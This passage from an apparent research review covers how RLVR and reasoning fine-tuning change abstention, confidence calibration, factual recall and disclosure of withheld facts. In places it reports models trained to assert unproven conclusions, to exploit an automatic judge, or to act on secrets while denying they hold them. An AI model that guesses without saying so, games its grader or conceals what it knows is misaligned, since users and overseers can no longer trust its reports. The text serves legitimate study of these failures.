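On UMWP, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 30 per cent of the problems before training and 8 per cent afterwards. Abstention fell in all four models on all three sets, and eight of the 12 final rates were 1 per cent or lower. The models were already poor at abstaining before training, when their average rates ranged from zero to about 20 per cent.

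One SUM problem is adapted from a question in which someone writes consecutive positive integers, starting with 1, on a blackboard and erases one of them. The task is to find the erased number from the average of the rest. Shi and colleagues deleted the words "starting with 1", which leaves too little information to solve the problem. After ordinary RLVR, the model assumed without any basis that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

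The scoring counted only the exact words "I don't know" in the answer box, so it may have missed some abstentions, both before and after training, in which a model explained what was missing without using those words. Even so, this is a proper comparison of RLVR with its starting models, and the change is in the direction expected from the reward arithmetic.

### A remedy that blanket abstention could pass

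Shi and colleagues then repeated the training with 10 per cent of the problems replaced by unanswerable versions. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote these by deleting or blurring a key fact, adding an impossible condition, asking about something the problem never mentioned, or removing the question. In a hand-checked sample, about 87 per cent of its edits worked as intended. The training rewarded only "I don't know" on the unanswerable problems and only the correct answer on the others.

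The table shows the scores after ordinary RLVR and after RLVR with the unanswerable problems. The first three rows are abstention rates, and the rest are accuracy on problems that have answers.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMWP | 0.01 → 0.81 | 0.08 → 0.85 | 0.00 → 0.04 | 0.00 → 0.79 |
| SelfAware | 0.01 → 0.94 | 0.09 → 0.99 | 0.16 → 0.35 | 0.01 → 0.70 |
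| SUM | 0.01 → 0.73 | 0.02 → 0.90 | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.00 → 0.75 |
| GSM8K | 0.90 → 0.88 | 0.90 → 0.85 | 0.80 → 0.80 | 0.83 → 0.79 |
| MATH500 | 0.70 → 0.70 | 0.72 → 0.72 | 0.70 → 0.70 | 0.43 → 0.40 |
| Olympiad problems | 0.25 → 0.23 | 0.25 → 0.23 | 0.23 → 0.22 | 0.11 → 0.09 |
| Minerva (undergraduate level) | 0.24 → 0.22 | 0.23 → 0.19 | 0.17 → 0.17 | 0.17 → 0.19 |
| AMC 2023 | 0.55 → 0.47 | 0.57 → 0.50 | 0.57 → 0.47 | 0.15 → 0.12 |

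The three larger models learned to abstain, and their scores fell by up to 5 percentage points on most of the mathematics tests. The Qwen models lost 7 to 10 points on AMC 2023, but that test has only 40 problems. The 1.5-billion-parameter model lost the most, though it had hardly learned to abstain, so some of its loss may be noise. It started abstaining often only when unanswerable problems made up 30 per cent of the training set.

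Shi and colleagues take the SelfAware result as evidence that the models learned to recognise the limits of their own knowledge, because the training contained no factual questions. But all five test sets with answerable questions were mathematical, so a model that said "I don't know" to every factual question would score 1.00 on SelfAware and lose nothing on the other tests. Both 7-billion-parameter models also abstained more on SelfAware than on the mathematics problems they had trained for, which is a little suspicious. The original SelfAware also contains questions with known answers, so the researchers could have checked whether the models still answered those.

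The reward is also a poor match for the claim. Abstaining is rewarded only when a problem is defective, whereas a model that knows its own limits would also abstain on sound problems that are too hard for it. There is a small indirect incentive to abstain on those. If a model can't tell defective problems from sound ones, abstaining earns 0.1 on average and answering earns 0.9 times its chance of solving a sound problem, so abstaining earns more when that chance is below 11 per cent. But the model then learns to bet that a hard problem is defective.

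*Abstain-R1* (2026) also uses unanswerable questions in GRPO, but its reward scores both the abstention and the clarification that follows. A model that had only learned to say "I don't know" more often would score poorly on the clarification.

YaJie Yin (2026), in *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists*, included the control that SelfAware lacked. The prompts told models to act on an analysis, without asking whether it was sound. Some of the analyses had a statistical flaw, such as a confounding factor, and others were fine. Yin compared four models with 14 billion parameters:

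| Model | Correctly declines a flawed claim | Wrongly declines a sound claim |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B chat model | 25% | 8.9% |
| R1-Distill-14B | 10% | 28.5% |
| Trained to judge evidence | 100% | 1.1% |
| Same training, with claims and answers mismatched | 5% | 91.1% |

The distilled model did worse than the chat model in both directions, rather like the SFT models of Kini and colleagues, which declined news questions at nearly the same rate whether or not they could have known the answer. The last row shows that training on abstention can go badly wrong, since that model rejected nearly all sound claims. A test with only flawed claims would not have revealed this.

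The first column is based on 40 prompts per model, so the chat model and the distilled model differ by only six responses. Other language models rated the responses, and the second column comes from an automatic judge that Yin calls untrustworthy on this material. SFT alone also reached 100 per cent, so we can't tell from this experiment what the reinforcement learning added.

### AbstentionBench

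*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is a much broader test, drawn from 20 datasets, with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions have no known answer, rest on a false premise or depend on opinion. Others leave out essential information, such as a dog's weight in a question about how much medicine to give it at 5 milligrams per kilogram. The researchers counted a response as an abstention if it expressed real uncertainty or pointed out the problem. A language model judged the responses and agreed with human labels 88 per cent of the time.

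Their headline finding is that reasoning fine-tuning reduces abstention by 24 per cent on average. This is the average fall in recall, in percentage points, for two models trained by SFT on reasoning traces. (Recall is the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains.) They also tested the Tülu 3 models before and after RLVR, which had a much smaller effect:

| Starting model and training | Recall before | Recall after | Accuracy on answerable questions |
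|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, SFT (s1.1-32B) | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.75 → 0.80 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, SFT (R1-Distill-Llama-70B) | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.78 → 0.81 |
| Tülu 3 8B after DPO, RLVR | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.74 → 0.75 |
| Tülu 3 70B after DPO, RLVR | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.79 → 0.79 |

The Tülu degradation of one or two points is small compared with 20 or 28, though Kirichenko and colleagues describe it as surprising. As with refusal, the SFT models also improved more in accuracy, so these comparisons are between heavy and light training. The hallucination tax experiments show that RLVR can suppress abstention much more than it did in Tülu 3.

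New figures from Tu and colleagues also suggest that SFT is enough to cause a large drop in how often models leave questions unanswered. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492 factual questions unanswered, compared with 76 for the distilled model of that size and 63 for one trained by reinforcement learning. At 14 billion parameters, the counts were 1,136, 102 and 103, in the same order. Accuracy on the questions that all the models at a given size attempted stayed flat or fell slightly, so the extra answers didn't come with better knowledge. DeepSeek-R1 left 81 questions unanswered, compared with 480 for DeepSeek-V3. It was also more accurate on the questions that both attempted, perhaps because it recalls facts better. These are comparisons between released models, and R1 started from V3's base model rather than from the chat model.

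Longer reasoning didn't help the models recognize unanswerable questions. When Kirichenko and colleagues raised the limit on s1.1's reasoning from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy on mathematics and science questions improved, but its abstention stayed flat or got worse. The traces often contained doubts that were missing from the final answers. Counting those doubts as abstentions raised recall but produced more false alarms, particularly for s1.1, whose training encouraged it to keep questioning itself.

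*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but fail to say so. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, found something similar after reinforcement learning, and compared the trained models with the model they started from. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to decide whether a conclusion follows from a set of rules, and deliberately rewarded it for claiming that it does, even without a valid proof. In ten runs, the model ended up making that claim about nearly every conclusion. Yet a linear probe fitted before training still ranked a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one 92 to 99 per cent of the time, although the scores for false cases had shifted towards "true". This supports the idea that the reward changed what the models reported more than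 what they represented, at least on this artificial task.

### Paying for abstention can stop a model from answering

The obvious fix is to give abstaining a higher reward than a wrong answer. Jha and colleagues tried several rewards on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, with "I don't know" as a fifth option. Both starting models chose it about 7 per cent of the time, so training had some abstentions to reinforce. The break-even column shows how likely an answer must be to be correct before answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining.

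| Reward for abstaining | Break-even | Granite 2B: correct | Granite 2B: abstains | Qwen3 4B: correct | Qwen3 4B: abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1% | 0% | 60.6% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4% | 7% | 60.0% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0% | 78% | 55.7% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% | 100% | 48.0% | 41% |

Before training, Granite answered 47 per cent of the questions correctly when it could not abstain. It went from mostly answering to mostly abstaining as the break-even point passed that figure. Qwen's accuracy had been 67.5 per cent, just above the highest break-even point, and it never abstained on more than half of the questions. This suggests that the models responded partly to their overall success rate, not only to the individual question. They still distinguished between questions to some extent, as Qwen was right on 82 per cent of the questions it answered in the last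 row. The test set had only about 100 questions, so small differences mean little.

Bottman and Oblomkov saw the same abrupt change with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on school-level mathematics. The model was right 70.1 per cent of the time when it answered, so the break-even penalty for a wrong answer was 0.701/0.299, or about 2.3. It still answered most problems with a penalty of roughly 2.9, but almost none with a penalty of about 9.4. At the higher penalty, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 90 per cent. The model could presumably solve some of the problems that reliably, so the best policy would have been to answer those and skip the others, but training didn't produce that policy.

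*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model can get stuck abstaining. Once it abstains on nearly every attempt, it produces very few solutions for the reward to reinforce, so the update that would make it attempt solutions again shrinks towards zero. When the researchers gave a reward of 0.4 for abstaining and used an ordinary policy-gradient method, Qwen3-1.7B-Base ended up abstaining on every training problem. Granite had the reverse problem with open-ended mathematics.

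Their alternative, GracefulRL, changes the objective. If a is the reward for abstaining, it maximises

(1 − a) × log(chance of success) + a × log(1 − chance of error)

The first logarithm falls without limit as the chance of success approaches zero, so the push towards solving problems doesn't fade. In practice, a rare correct attempt gets a much larger weight. With the same reward of 0.4, the 1.7-billion-parameter model solved 21 per cent of the training problems and abstained on 58 per cent.

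Arora and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter model with five values of a, each paired with a phrase in the prompt that asked for more or less caution. On AIME problems, the most cautious phrase cut the error rate from 79.1 to 8.9 per cent while lowering the success rate by only 3.1 points. The model still answered too readily. With a = 0.8, a model that maximised its reward would answer only when at least 80 per cent sure, but under the most cautious phrase this model solved at most about 18 per cent of the problems, so no more than two-thirds of its answers were right.

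The model had trained only on mathematics problems with answers, but its habit of saying "I don't know" carried over to other subjects. Its F1 score on AbstentionBench rose from 0.472 under a fairly bold phrase to 0.677 under the most cautious one, compared with 0.590 for an ordinary Qwen3 chat model of the same size. F1 combines recall with precision, which is the share of abstentions that were appropriate. AbstentionBench is a better test than SelfAware, but the F1 score doesn't entirely rule out blanket abstention. If half the questions on a test are unanswerable, a model that always abstains has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, for an F1 score of 0.67.

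In the game Minesweeper, a reward for stopping safely raised the success rate from 67.4 to 77.4 per cent and cut errors from 17 to 6 per cent. But caution more often lowers accuracy. *KARL* (2026) notes that methods which train abstention explicitly still tend to do this, because they make models decline questions they could answer.

### Paying for calibrated confidence

Another approach is to have the model answer every question and say how confident it is. The user can then decide which answers to trust. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and receives

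correctness − (q − correctness)²

where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose an answer has a 30 per cent chance of being right. Claiming complete confidence earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, and claiming no confidence earns 0.3 − 0.3 = 0. The honest figure of 0.3 earns 0.09, which is the most the model can get for that answer. In general, an honest report earns p², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

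Some similar formulas lack this second property. If the penalty were the logarithmic score, an honest confidence report on the same answer would earn about −0.31. The model could earn 0 instead by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence.

Damani and colleagues compared RLCR with ordinary RLVR, starting both from the base model Qwen2.5-7B. They trained one pair of models on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

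| Model | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other tests | Calibration error, six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Ordinary RLVR reduced the calibration error on HotpotQA, but apparently only because the model became more accurate. Its error was 0.37 at 63 per cent accuracy, which is what a model would get if it always stated complete confidence. On the other tests, where accuracy barely changed, calibration got worse. RLCR was far better calibrated on both HotpotQA and the other tests, with almost no loss of accuracy. When the models were trained on mathematics instead, RLCR reduced the error on mathematics tests to 0.10, compared with 0.26 for RLVR.

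An error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large, and RLCR models sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted one another. Models that state their confidence also don't abstain until someone sets a cut-off below which their answers are withheld. When Arora and colleagues set a cut-off for RLCR models on mathematics, GracefulRL solved more problems than those models and made fewer errors.

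A developer could instead put the required confidence in the prompt and train the model to respect it. Earlier attempts at this failed, according to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), because the training signal got lost and the scale of the rewards was unstable. That scale can vary widely because the penalty rises from 1 for a 50 per cent target to 9 for a 90 per cent target and 99 for a 99 per cent target.

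### Measuring guesses in commercial models

AA-Omniscience, a factual knowledge test from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often commercial models guess when they don't know the answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model guessed on, out of those it failed to answer correctly.

The rate does not measure how many questions a model can answer correctly. Two models could each give 20 wrong answers to 100 questions. If the first answers 60 correctly and abstains on 20, its rate is 20/40, or 50 per cent. If the second answers only 20 correctly and abstains on 60, its rate is 20/80, or 25 per cent. The second looks more careful, although it makes just as many errors and gives a third as many correct answers.

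As with refusal, scores for finished products don't isolate the effect of reasoning training, because the products also differ in pretraining data, rewards and any training to abstain.

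## Recalling more of what is stored

A model may answer more questions after fine-tuning because it has become better at recalling facts from pretraining, rather than because it guesses more. It couldn't produce these facts when asked before, but it had already learned them, so the fine-tuning didn't teach them.

### Stored but out of reach

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested storage and recall separately, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave a model the original passage up to the point where the fact appears, and had it complete the sentence or answer a question. To test recall, they asked four questions without the passage, two of them in the reverse direction. For instance, a model may be able to say where Oasis played its first gig, but not which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

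By these tests, models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts. They failed to recall 26 to 34 per cent without thinking, and 11 or 12 per cent with it. Part of the gap between storage and recall comes from the scoring, because a model had to succeed on only one task for a fact to count as stored, but on all four questions for it to count as recalled.

In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) created a similar gap on purpose. They fine-tuned two copies of a small model on the capitals of fictional countries. One copy saw the facts only as statements, and the other saw them in five forms, including questions and dialogue. Both copies then learned 1,000 new capitals from the same set of statements.

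Both copies named the new capitals almost perfectly when prompted with "The capital of X is". When prompted with "- Capital of X:", a form neither had seen, the first copy got none right and the second got 97.7 per cent. Both had learned the new facts equally well, so the difference came from their earlier practice on other facts. Even when that practice used incorrect capitals, accuracy was 64 per cent. All of this training was supervised and concerned the wording of requests rather than reasoning, but it shows that a model can learn how to retrieve facts separately from learning the facts.

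### Medical codes, with and without directions

Zhang and colleagues looked for the same separation in eight pairs of released models, each with an instruct (chat) version and a reasoning version. In one condition, they asked for the answer alone. In another, they told the model to recall the category and structure of a medical code, consider each of the four options, and then choose. These are the percentages correct:

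| Pair | Instruct, answer only | Reasoning, answer only | Instruct, with directions | Reasoning, with directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 37.9 | 48.2 | 46.9 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.8 | 40.0 | 40.6 | 42.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 39.8 | 49.8 | 48.9 | 47.6 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 54.2 | 64.1 | 63.1 | 58.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 54.1 | 77.8 | 71.7 | 79.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.6 | 79.4 | 78.5 | 77.4 |
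| Kimi-K2 | 59.5 | 83.4 | 75.0 | 83.0 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 69.9 | 90.5 | 87.5 | 91.1 |

The gap between DeepSeek-V3 and R1 shrank from 23.7 to 7.5 percentage points. The directions contained no medical facts, so V3 must have stored much of what it had failed to produce. About half of the improvement came from simply asking for an explanation, which cut the gap to 15.8 points without the directions.

These pairs can't show that reinforcement learning caused the better recall, because the reasoning models wrote a reasoning trace even when prompted for only the answer. Thinking alone can make a large difference, as with refusal in Qwen3. DeepSeek V3.1 is a single model with thinking and non-thinking modes, and the gap between them was the largest of any pair, at 26.8 points.

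Zhang and colleagues argue that reasoning models are better at working through a hierarchy of facts. They tested this by asking V3 and R1 for the nearest category containing two patent codes. R1 recalled the path through the hierarchy less accurately than V3 when the path was short and more accurately when it was long. They asked only 20 questions at each length, but the pattern fits their explanation.

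The distilled model did less well. On medical codes, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on R1's traces scored 37.5 per cent with the answer-only prompt. The Qwen base model it started from had scored 22.1 per cent, and the ordinary instruct model scored 37.9 per cent. Zhang and colleagues read 40 of the distilled model's wrong responses and found that in 80 per cent of them it wrote phrases such as "wait" but never really abandoned its first idea. SFT on R1's traces seems to have taught it to use the language of self-correction without searching for other answers.

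### Training on one set of facts and testing another

Zhang and colleagues ran a controlled experiment to isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. They used questions from PopQA, a test of facts about people, places and creative works, and counted how often each question's subject and answer appeared close together in Dolma, a large public collection of pretraining text. They used pairs that never appeared together as a proxy for facts Qwen3-8B hadn't seen, and pairs that did so more than 100 times as a proxy for facts it had. From both groups, they kept only questions that the model had failed in three separate runs.

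This left 731 rare facts for training and 208 common facts for testing. The training questions asked about directors, screenwriters, genres, producers and authors, while most test questions asked about composers, parents and capitals. Reinforcement learning on the rare facts raised recall of the common ones from 0 to 10.1 per cent, or 21 questions. SFT on the same data raised it to 0.96 per cent, or two questions. For the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, the figures for reinforcement learning and SFT were 7.05 and 0.64 per cent respectively.

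Neither kind of training included the test facts, so the gain must have come from something the model could already do. The starting figure of zero may be too low, however, because it results from how the researchers chose the questions. A model with a 10 per cent chance of answering a question correctly fails three times in a row 73 per cent of the time, so the tested model might have got some of these questions right on a fourth attempt without training. The SFT result suggests that this effect is small.

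The training facts may not have been new to Qwen, because Dolma isn't its own training data. If they were new, the model's correct answers in training must have been guesses or inferences, and the reward reinforced those. A response also received the reward if a correct answer appeared anywhere in it, so naming several candidates could improve the model's chances. A composer is hard to guess, but 25 of the 208 test questions asked for an occupation, religion, sport or country, where a guess has a fair chance of being right.

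### Moving probability to the right answer

In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train three chat models to answer factual questions with a single name or phrase, without any written reasoning. A larger language model judged the answers, and the reward was the usual 1 or 0. They removed every test question that asked for the same fact as a training question.

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
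|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.5 → 69.9% | 54.9 → 65.9% | 49.4 → 59.9% |
| Natural Questions | 30.2 → 46.4% | 22.8 → 36.9% | 21.4 → 34.1% |
| PopQA | 23.5 → 31.4% | 21.1 → 27.5% | 17.0 → 22.3% |
| SimpleQA | 5.4 → 4.7% | 3.6 → 4.3% | 4.2 → 3.9% |

The average relative gain across all 12 results is about 27 per cent. Scores on SimpleQA, a set of deliberately hard questions, barely changed because the starting models so rarely answered correctly that training had few correct answers to reinforce.

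To see which answers improved, Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question from the starting models. They looked at the Natural Questions items that these models got wrong when they always chose the most probable next token. Training corrected 6 to 13 per cent of these errors when the correct answer never appeared in the samples, about 52 per cent when it appeared in 9 to 16 samples, and about 84 per cent when it appeared in at least 65.

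An invented example shows what it means to move probability. Suppose a model gives these answers to the question about the Boardwalk club:

| Answer | Probability before training | Probability after training |
|---|---|---|
| Oasis (correct) | 0.02 | 0.45 |
| The Stone Roses | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| All other bands | 0.58 | 0.35 |

The model could already produce the right name, but it was far more likely to give a wrong one. If p is the probability of the right answer, the chance of seeing it at least once in k samples is 1 − (1 − p)^k:

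| Number of samples | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 45% |
| 2 | 4% | 70% |
| 32 | 48% | nearly 100% |
| 256 | 99% | nearly 100% |

Yang and colleagues found this pattern across whole tests. The trained models did about as well with one or two samples as the starting models did with 16 or 32. With 256 samples each, the trained and starting models did almost equally well. The researchers conclude that training mainly made existing knowledge easier to access.

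That is probably right, but success within 256 samples doesn't prove that a model had stored a fact. A model guessing at random from 100 countries would have a 92 per cent chance of naming the right one at least once in 256 attempts. The better evidence is that the trained models gave more correct first answers to questions that weren't in the training data.

The most useful training questions were those whose answers never appeared in the 128 samples. They made up about 18 per cent of the data, yet training on them alone recovered 83 per cent of the full gain. Training on the same number of questions with moderately accessible answers recovered 70 per cent, and training on the same number with easy answers recovered 31 per cent. The percentages add up to more than 100 because each comes from a separate run.

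A model that fails a question in all 128 samples can still answer it correctly later. If each sample has a 0.001 probability of being correct, there is an 88 per cent chance that all 128 will be wrong. Training made five attempts at each question in each of eight passes, or 40 in total, which gives a 4 per cent chance of at least one correct answer. Among 1,800 such questions, about 70 would earn a reward even if the probability of a correct answer never rose. A single success in a group of five has an advantage of +2, so GRPO reinforces it strongly.

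The gains transferred between datasets, except to or from SimpleQA, but they may depend on the training format. In *From Storage to Access*, Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar method called Unlock on two Qwen models. They trained the models on questions that required combining several facts, with some related facts supplied in the prompt. Accuracy on three tests of single facts rose by at most 1.2 percentage points.

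### Fresh samples or wrong answers

The two groups disagree about which part of reinforcement learning improves recall. Zhang and colleagues credit repeated on-policy sampling. They compared GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which samples answers from the model, keeps only the correct ones and trains on those by SFT. Unlike GRPO, it never makes wrong answers less likely. All these runs started from Qwen3-8B and used the same data:

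| Training | Source of the training answers | Recall of the 208 test facts |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Dataset | 0.96% |
| Rejection sampling | Model, sampled once at the start | 2.40% |
| Rejection sampling | Model, sampled afresh for every batch | 9.62% |
| GRPO | Model, sampled once at the start | 3.37% |
| GRPO | Model, sampled afresh for every pass through the data | 7.69% |
| GRPO | Model, sampled afresh for every update | 10.1% |

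With fresh samples, the two methods differed by a single question.

Yang and colleagues also credit learning from wrong answers. In their experiments, rejection sampling did much worse than GRPO. On Natural Questions, the Llama model reached 36.7 per cent with rejection sampling and 46.4 per cent with GRPO. DPO also learns from wrong answers, but from a fixed set of pairs, and it barely helped. They conclude that a model needs both fresh samples and negative feedback.

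The disagreement may partly reflect how often each group refreshed the samples. For rejection sampling, Yang and colleagues collected one correct answer per question and trained on the whole set before sampling again, while Zhang and colleagues sampled for every batch. Some of the advantage that Yang and colleagues attribute to training on wrong answers could therefore come from fresher data. However, the near-tie in Zhang and colleagues' experiment is based on only 20 and 21 correct answers. Their confidence interval for the difference runs from −3.9 to +4.8 percentage points, so negative feedback could still account for a good part of the gain.

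SFT can be more effective than these comparisons suggest. On PopQA, Yang and colleagues' SFT raised the Qwen model's score from 17.0 to 22.1 per cent, almost the same result as reinforcement learning. The training and test questions came from the same dataset, so the model may have learned to handle that kind of question, much as the fictional capitals became easier to retrieve after practice with other forms.

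### What thinking adds

Training without written reasoning seems to raise the probability of answers a model could already produce, whereas thinking may let it produce answers it otherwise could not. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested three models with thinking on and off. The advantage of thinking persisted, and often grew, as they increased the number of samples to 100.

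Some of that advantage does not depend on the trace's content. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's trace with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy on a checked version of SimpleQA was 26.2 per cent, compared with 20.6 per cent with thinking off. The extra tokens apparently give the model more computation before it answers. Related facts in the trace helped further. Giving the model a short list of these facts, with statements of the answer removed, recovered most of the benefit of thinking even with thinking off. But the model can invent such facts, and traces with invented facts led to wrong answers more often.

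### What training on mathematics leaves undone

Ma and Hewitt (2026) argue in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* that training on mathematics and code doesn't teach models to reason well about facts. They added "think step-by-step" to the prompt for their main model, GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. Its score rose from 60.1 to 61.2 per cent on TriviaQA and from 30.7 to 32.0 on Natural Questions, but fell from 80.9 to 80.4 on a mathematics test. They infer that the model already reasoned as well as it could about mathematics, but not about facts.

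The effect is small, averaging 0.8 points across four models on the factual tests, and the contrast with mathematics didn't hold for GPT-5.2, which improved on both. Further training gives stronger evidence. Ma and Hewitt rewarded GPT-OSS-20B for correct answers to TriviaQA questions, with thinking on, and tested it on several datasets:

| Test | Before | After SFT on its own correct traces | After reinforcement learning |
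|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 60.1% | 63.8% | 70.0% |
| Natural Questions | 30.7% | 31.5% | 34.9% |
| HotpotQA | 25.5% | 26.0% | 27.6% |
| SimpleQA | 3.5% | 4.0% | 4.1% |

So this model could recall more than it did after its original reasoning training. The experiment doesn't show whether that training had raised or lowered recall, because Ma and Hewitt had no earlier checkpoint to test.

All the gains shown in controlled experiments come from rewarding correct facts, so a developer who trains on mathematics can't assume the same benefit. Damani and colleagues tested the base model Qwen2.5-7B on facts before and after RLVR on mathematics alone. Its calibration error rose from 0.37 to 0.43 on TriviaQA and from 0.81 to 0.84 on SimpleQA. If the trained model always claimed full confidence, as their other RLVR model apparently did, these errors correspond to accuracies of 57 per cent on TriviaQA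 and 16 per cent on SimpleQA. The starting model had scored 57.8 and 13.5 per cent, so recall probably changed very little while overconfidence grew.

*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) compares released models and finds that calibration also varied with the training route. On TriviaQA, models trained with only SFT or only reinforcement learning were worse calibrated than their non-reasoning counterparts, but a model trained with both was better calibrated.

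### Better recall or more guessing

None of the three groups that rewarded correct facts reports how often their models declined to answer before and after training. Under their rewards, a wrong answer scored no lower than declining to answer, so some of the gain could come from models attempting questions they used to decline.

Accuracy alone doesn't measure how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. In *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Grok 4 and GPT-5 both answered 39 per cent of the questions correctly, but Grok 4 answered about 39 per cent wrongly and GPT-5 about 49 per cent.

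Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, varied the length of reasoning in 14 models without training them further, and counted right, wrong and declined answers separately. On SimpleQA, longer reasoning raised gpt-oss-20b's share of wrong answers by 25 percentage points, with no consistent gain in accuracy. The model had declined to answer 95 per cent of the newly wrong questions when its reasoning was shorter.

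However, guessing is unlikely to explain most of Yang and colleagues' gains. Their Qwen model improved by 12.7 points on Natural Questions. If the whole gain came from guessing on questions it used to decline, and 20 per cent of those guesses were right, the model must have previously declined 64 per cent of all questions. That is implausible, because the prompt told it to answer with a single name or phrase.

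The wording of answers may explain more of the improvement. Yang and colleagues had people check 100 answers from before training and 100 from after. The number accepted by the automatic judge rose by 14, from 45 to 59, but the number people counted as correct rose by only eight, from 56 to 64. The judge never accepted a wrong answer, which the researchers cite as evidence against reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring). But it rejected 11 correct answers before training and only five afterwards, so part of the measured improvement came from answers being easier for the judge to recognise as correct. Ma and Hewitt's TriviaQA score likewise rose by 27 points under exact match, but by only 10 under their more lenient measure.

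Calderon and colleagues offer some evidence that thinking improves recall, not just guessing. In models built for thinking, it recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the stored facts that the models had failed to recall directly, but only 5 to 20 per cent of the facts they hadn't stored. If thinking only improved guessing, these rates would probably have been closer, although stored facts may also be easier to guess.

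Ma and Hewitt's examples show that it is hard to distinguish better recall from a learned habit of supplying an answer in a single trace. Asked which country's largest hydroelectric plant is the Manuel M. Torres Dam, the trained model considered Mexico, Venezuela, Vietnam and Colombia before correctly choosing Mexico. Asked about Canada's first woman prime minister, the original model replied that Canada had never had one, while the trained model named Kim Campbell. That was better recall, but a model that has learned to supply a name whenever a question implies that one exists will also do so when the question's premise is false.

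## Revealing what a model was trained to withhold

Reasoning training might also make a model more likely to reveal facts that it could already recall but was trained or instructed to withhold. The best evidence comes from tests with confidential records in the prompt. The evidence on political censorship is much weaker, because the best-known example is a developer's informal observation about its own model, and the studies of censorship don't compare models before and after reinforcement learning.

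### Checking that the model knows

An evasive answer counts as withholding only if the model has the information it leaves out. Researchers can ensure this by supplying the information themselves. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) used ordinary supervised fine-tuning to build three kinds of model that act on information but deny having it. The first gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without ever saying it. The second follows an encoded instruction in its prompt but does not reveal it. The third gives advice suited to a user of one gender while claiming not to know the user's gender.

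To check that each model had learned its secret, the researchers gave it a task that it could do well only by using the secret. For example, they asked the first model for hints about any word, to see whether it kept choosing the secret one. The fine-tuned models did far better than the originals, and about as well as the originals did with the secret stated in the prompt. Because these tests don't require a model to state its secret, they can show that it has the knowledge even if every attempt to extract it fails.

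Cywiński and colleagues then had a smaller model guess each secret with the help of various extraction methods. The most effective methods had the model with the secret continue text that someone else had started, instead of answering a question. Reading that model's internal activations also helped, but less.

Planted secrets may not resemble what commercial developers train their models to withhold. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) therefore studied Chinese models that give false or evasive answers about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. The researchers asked two Qwen3 models 90 questions and compared the answers with more than 1,500 facts drawn from GPT-4.1-mini's answers. They kept a fact only if it appeared in at least three of 20 answers and another model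 confirmed it.

The Qwen models occasionally answered correctly, which suggests that they had the knowledge. Stronger evidence comes from methods that supply no information about the sensitive topics. Ten ordinary answers per question from Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking covered 26 per cent of the facts. After the model was fine-tuned on examples of honesty about unrelated subjects, its answers covered 73 per cent. The fine-tuning could not have taught the model these facts, so the model must have known most of them already. When the researchers presented the models' own false answers as another model's work, the models could also recognise them as false almost as accurately as GPT-4.1-mini could.

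The 73 per cent figure may be slightly too high because some of the covered facts could be lucky guesses. A fact counted as covered if one answer in ten mentioned it and none contradicted it. For example, when asked how people in China remember Tiananmen Square, a model could easily guess candles but not the image of Tank Man.

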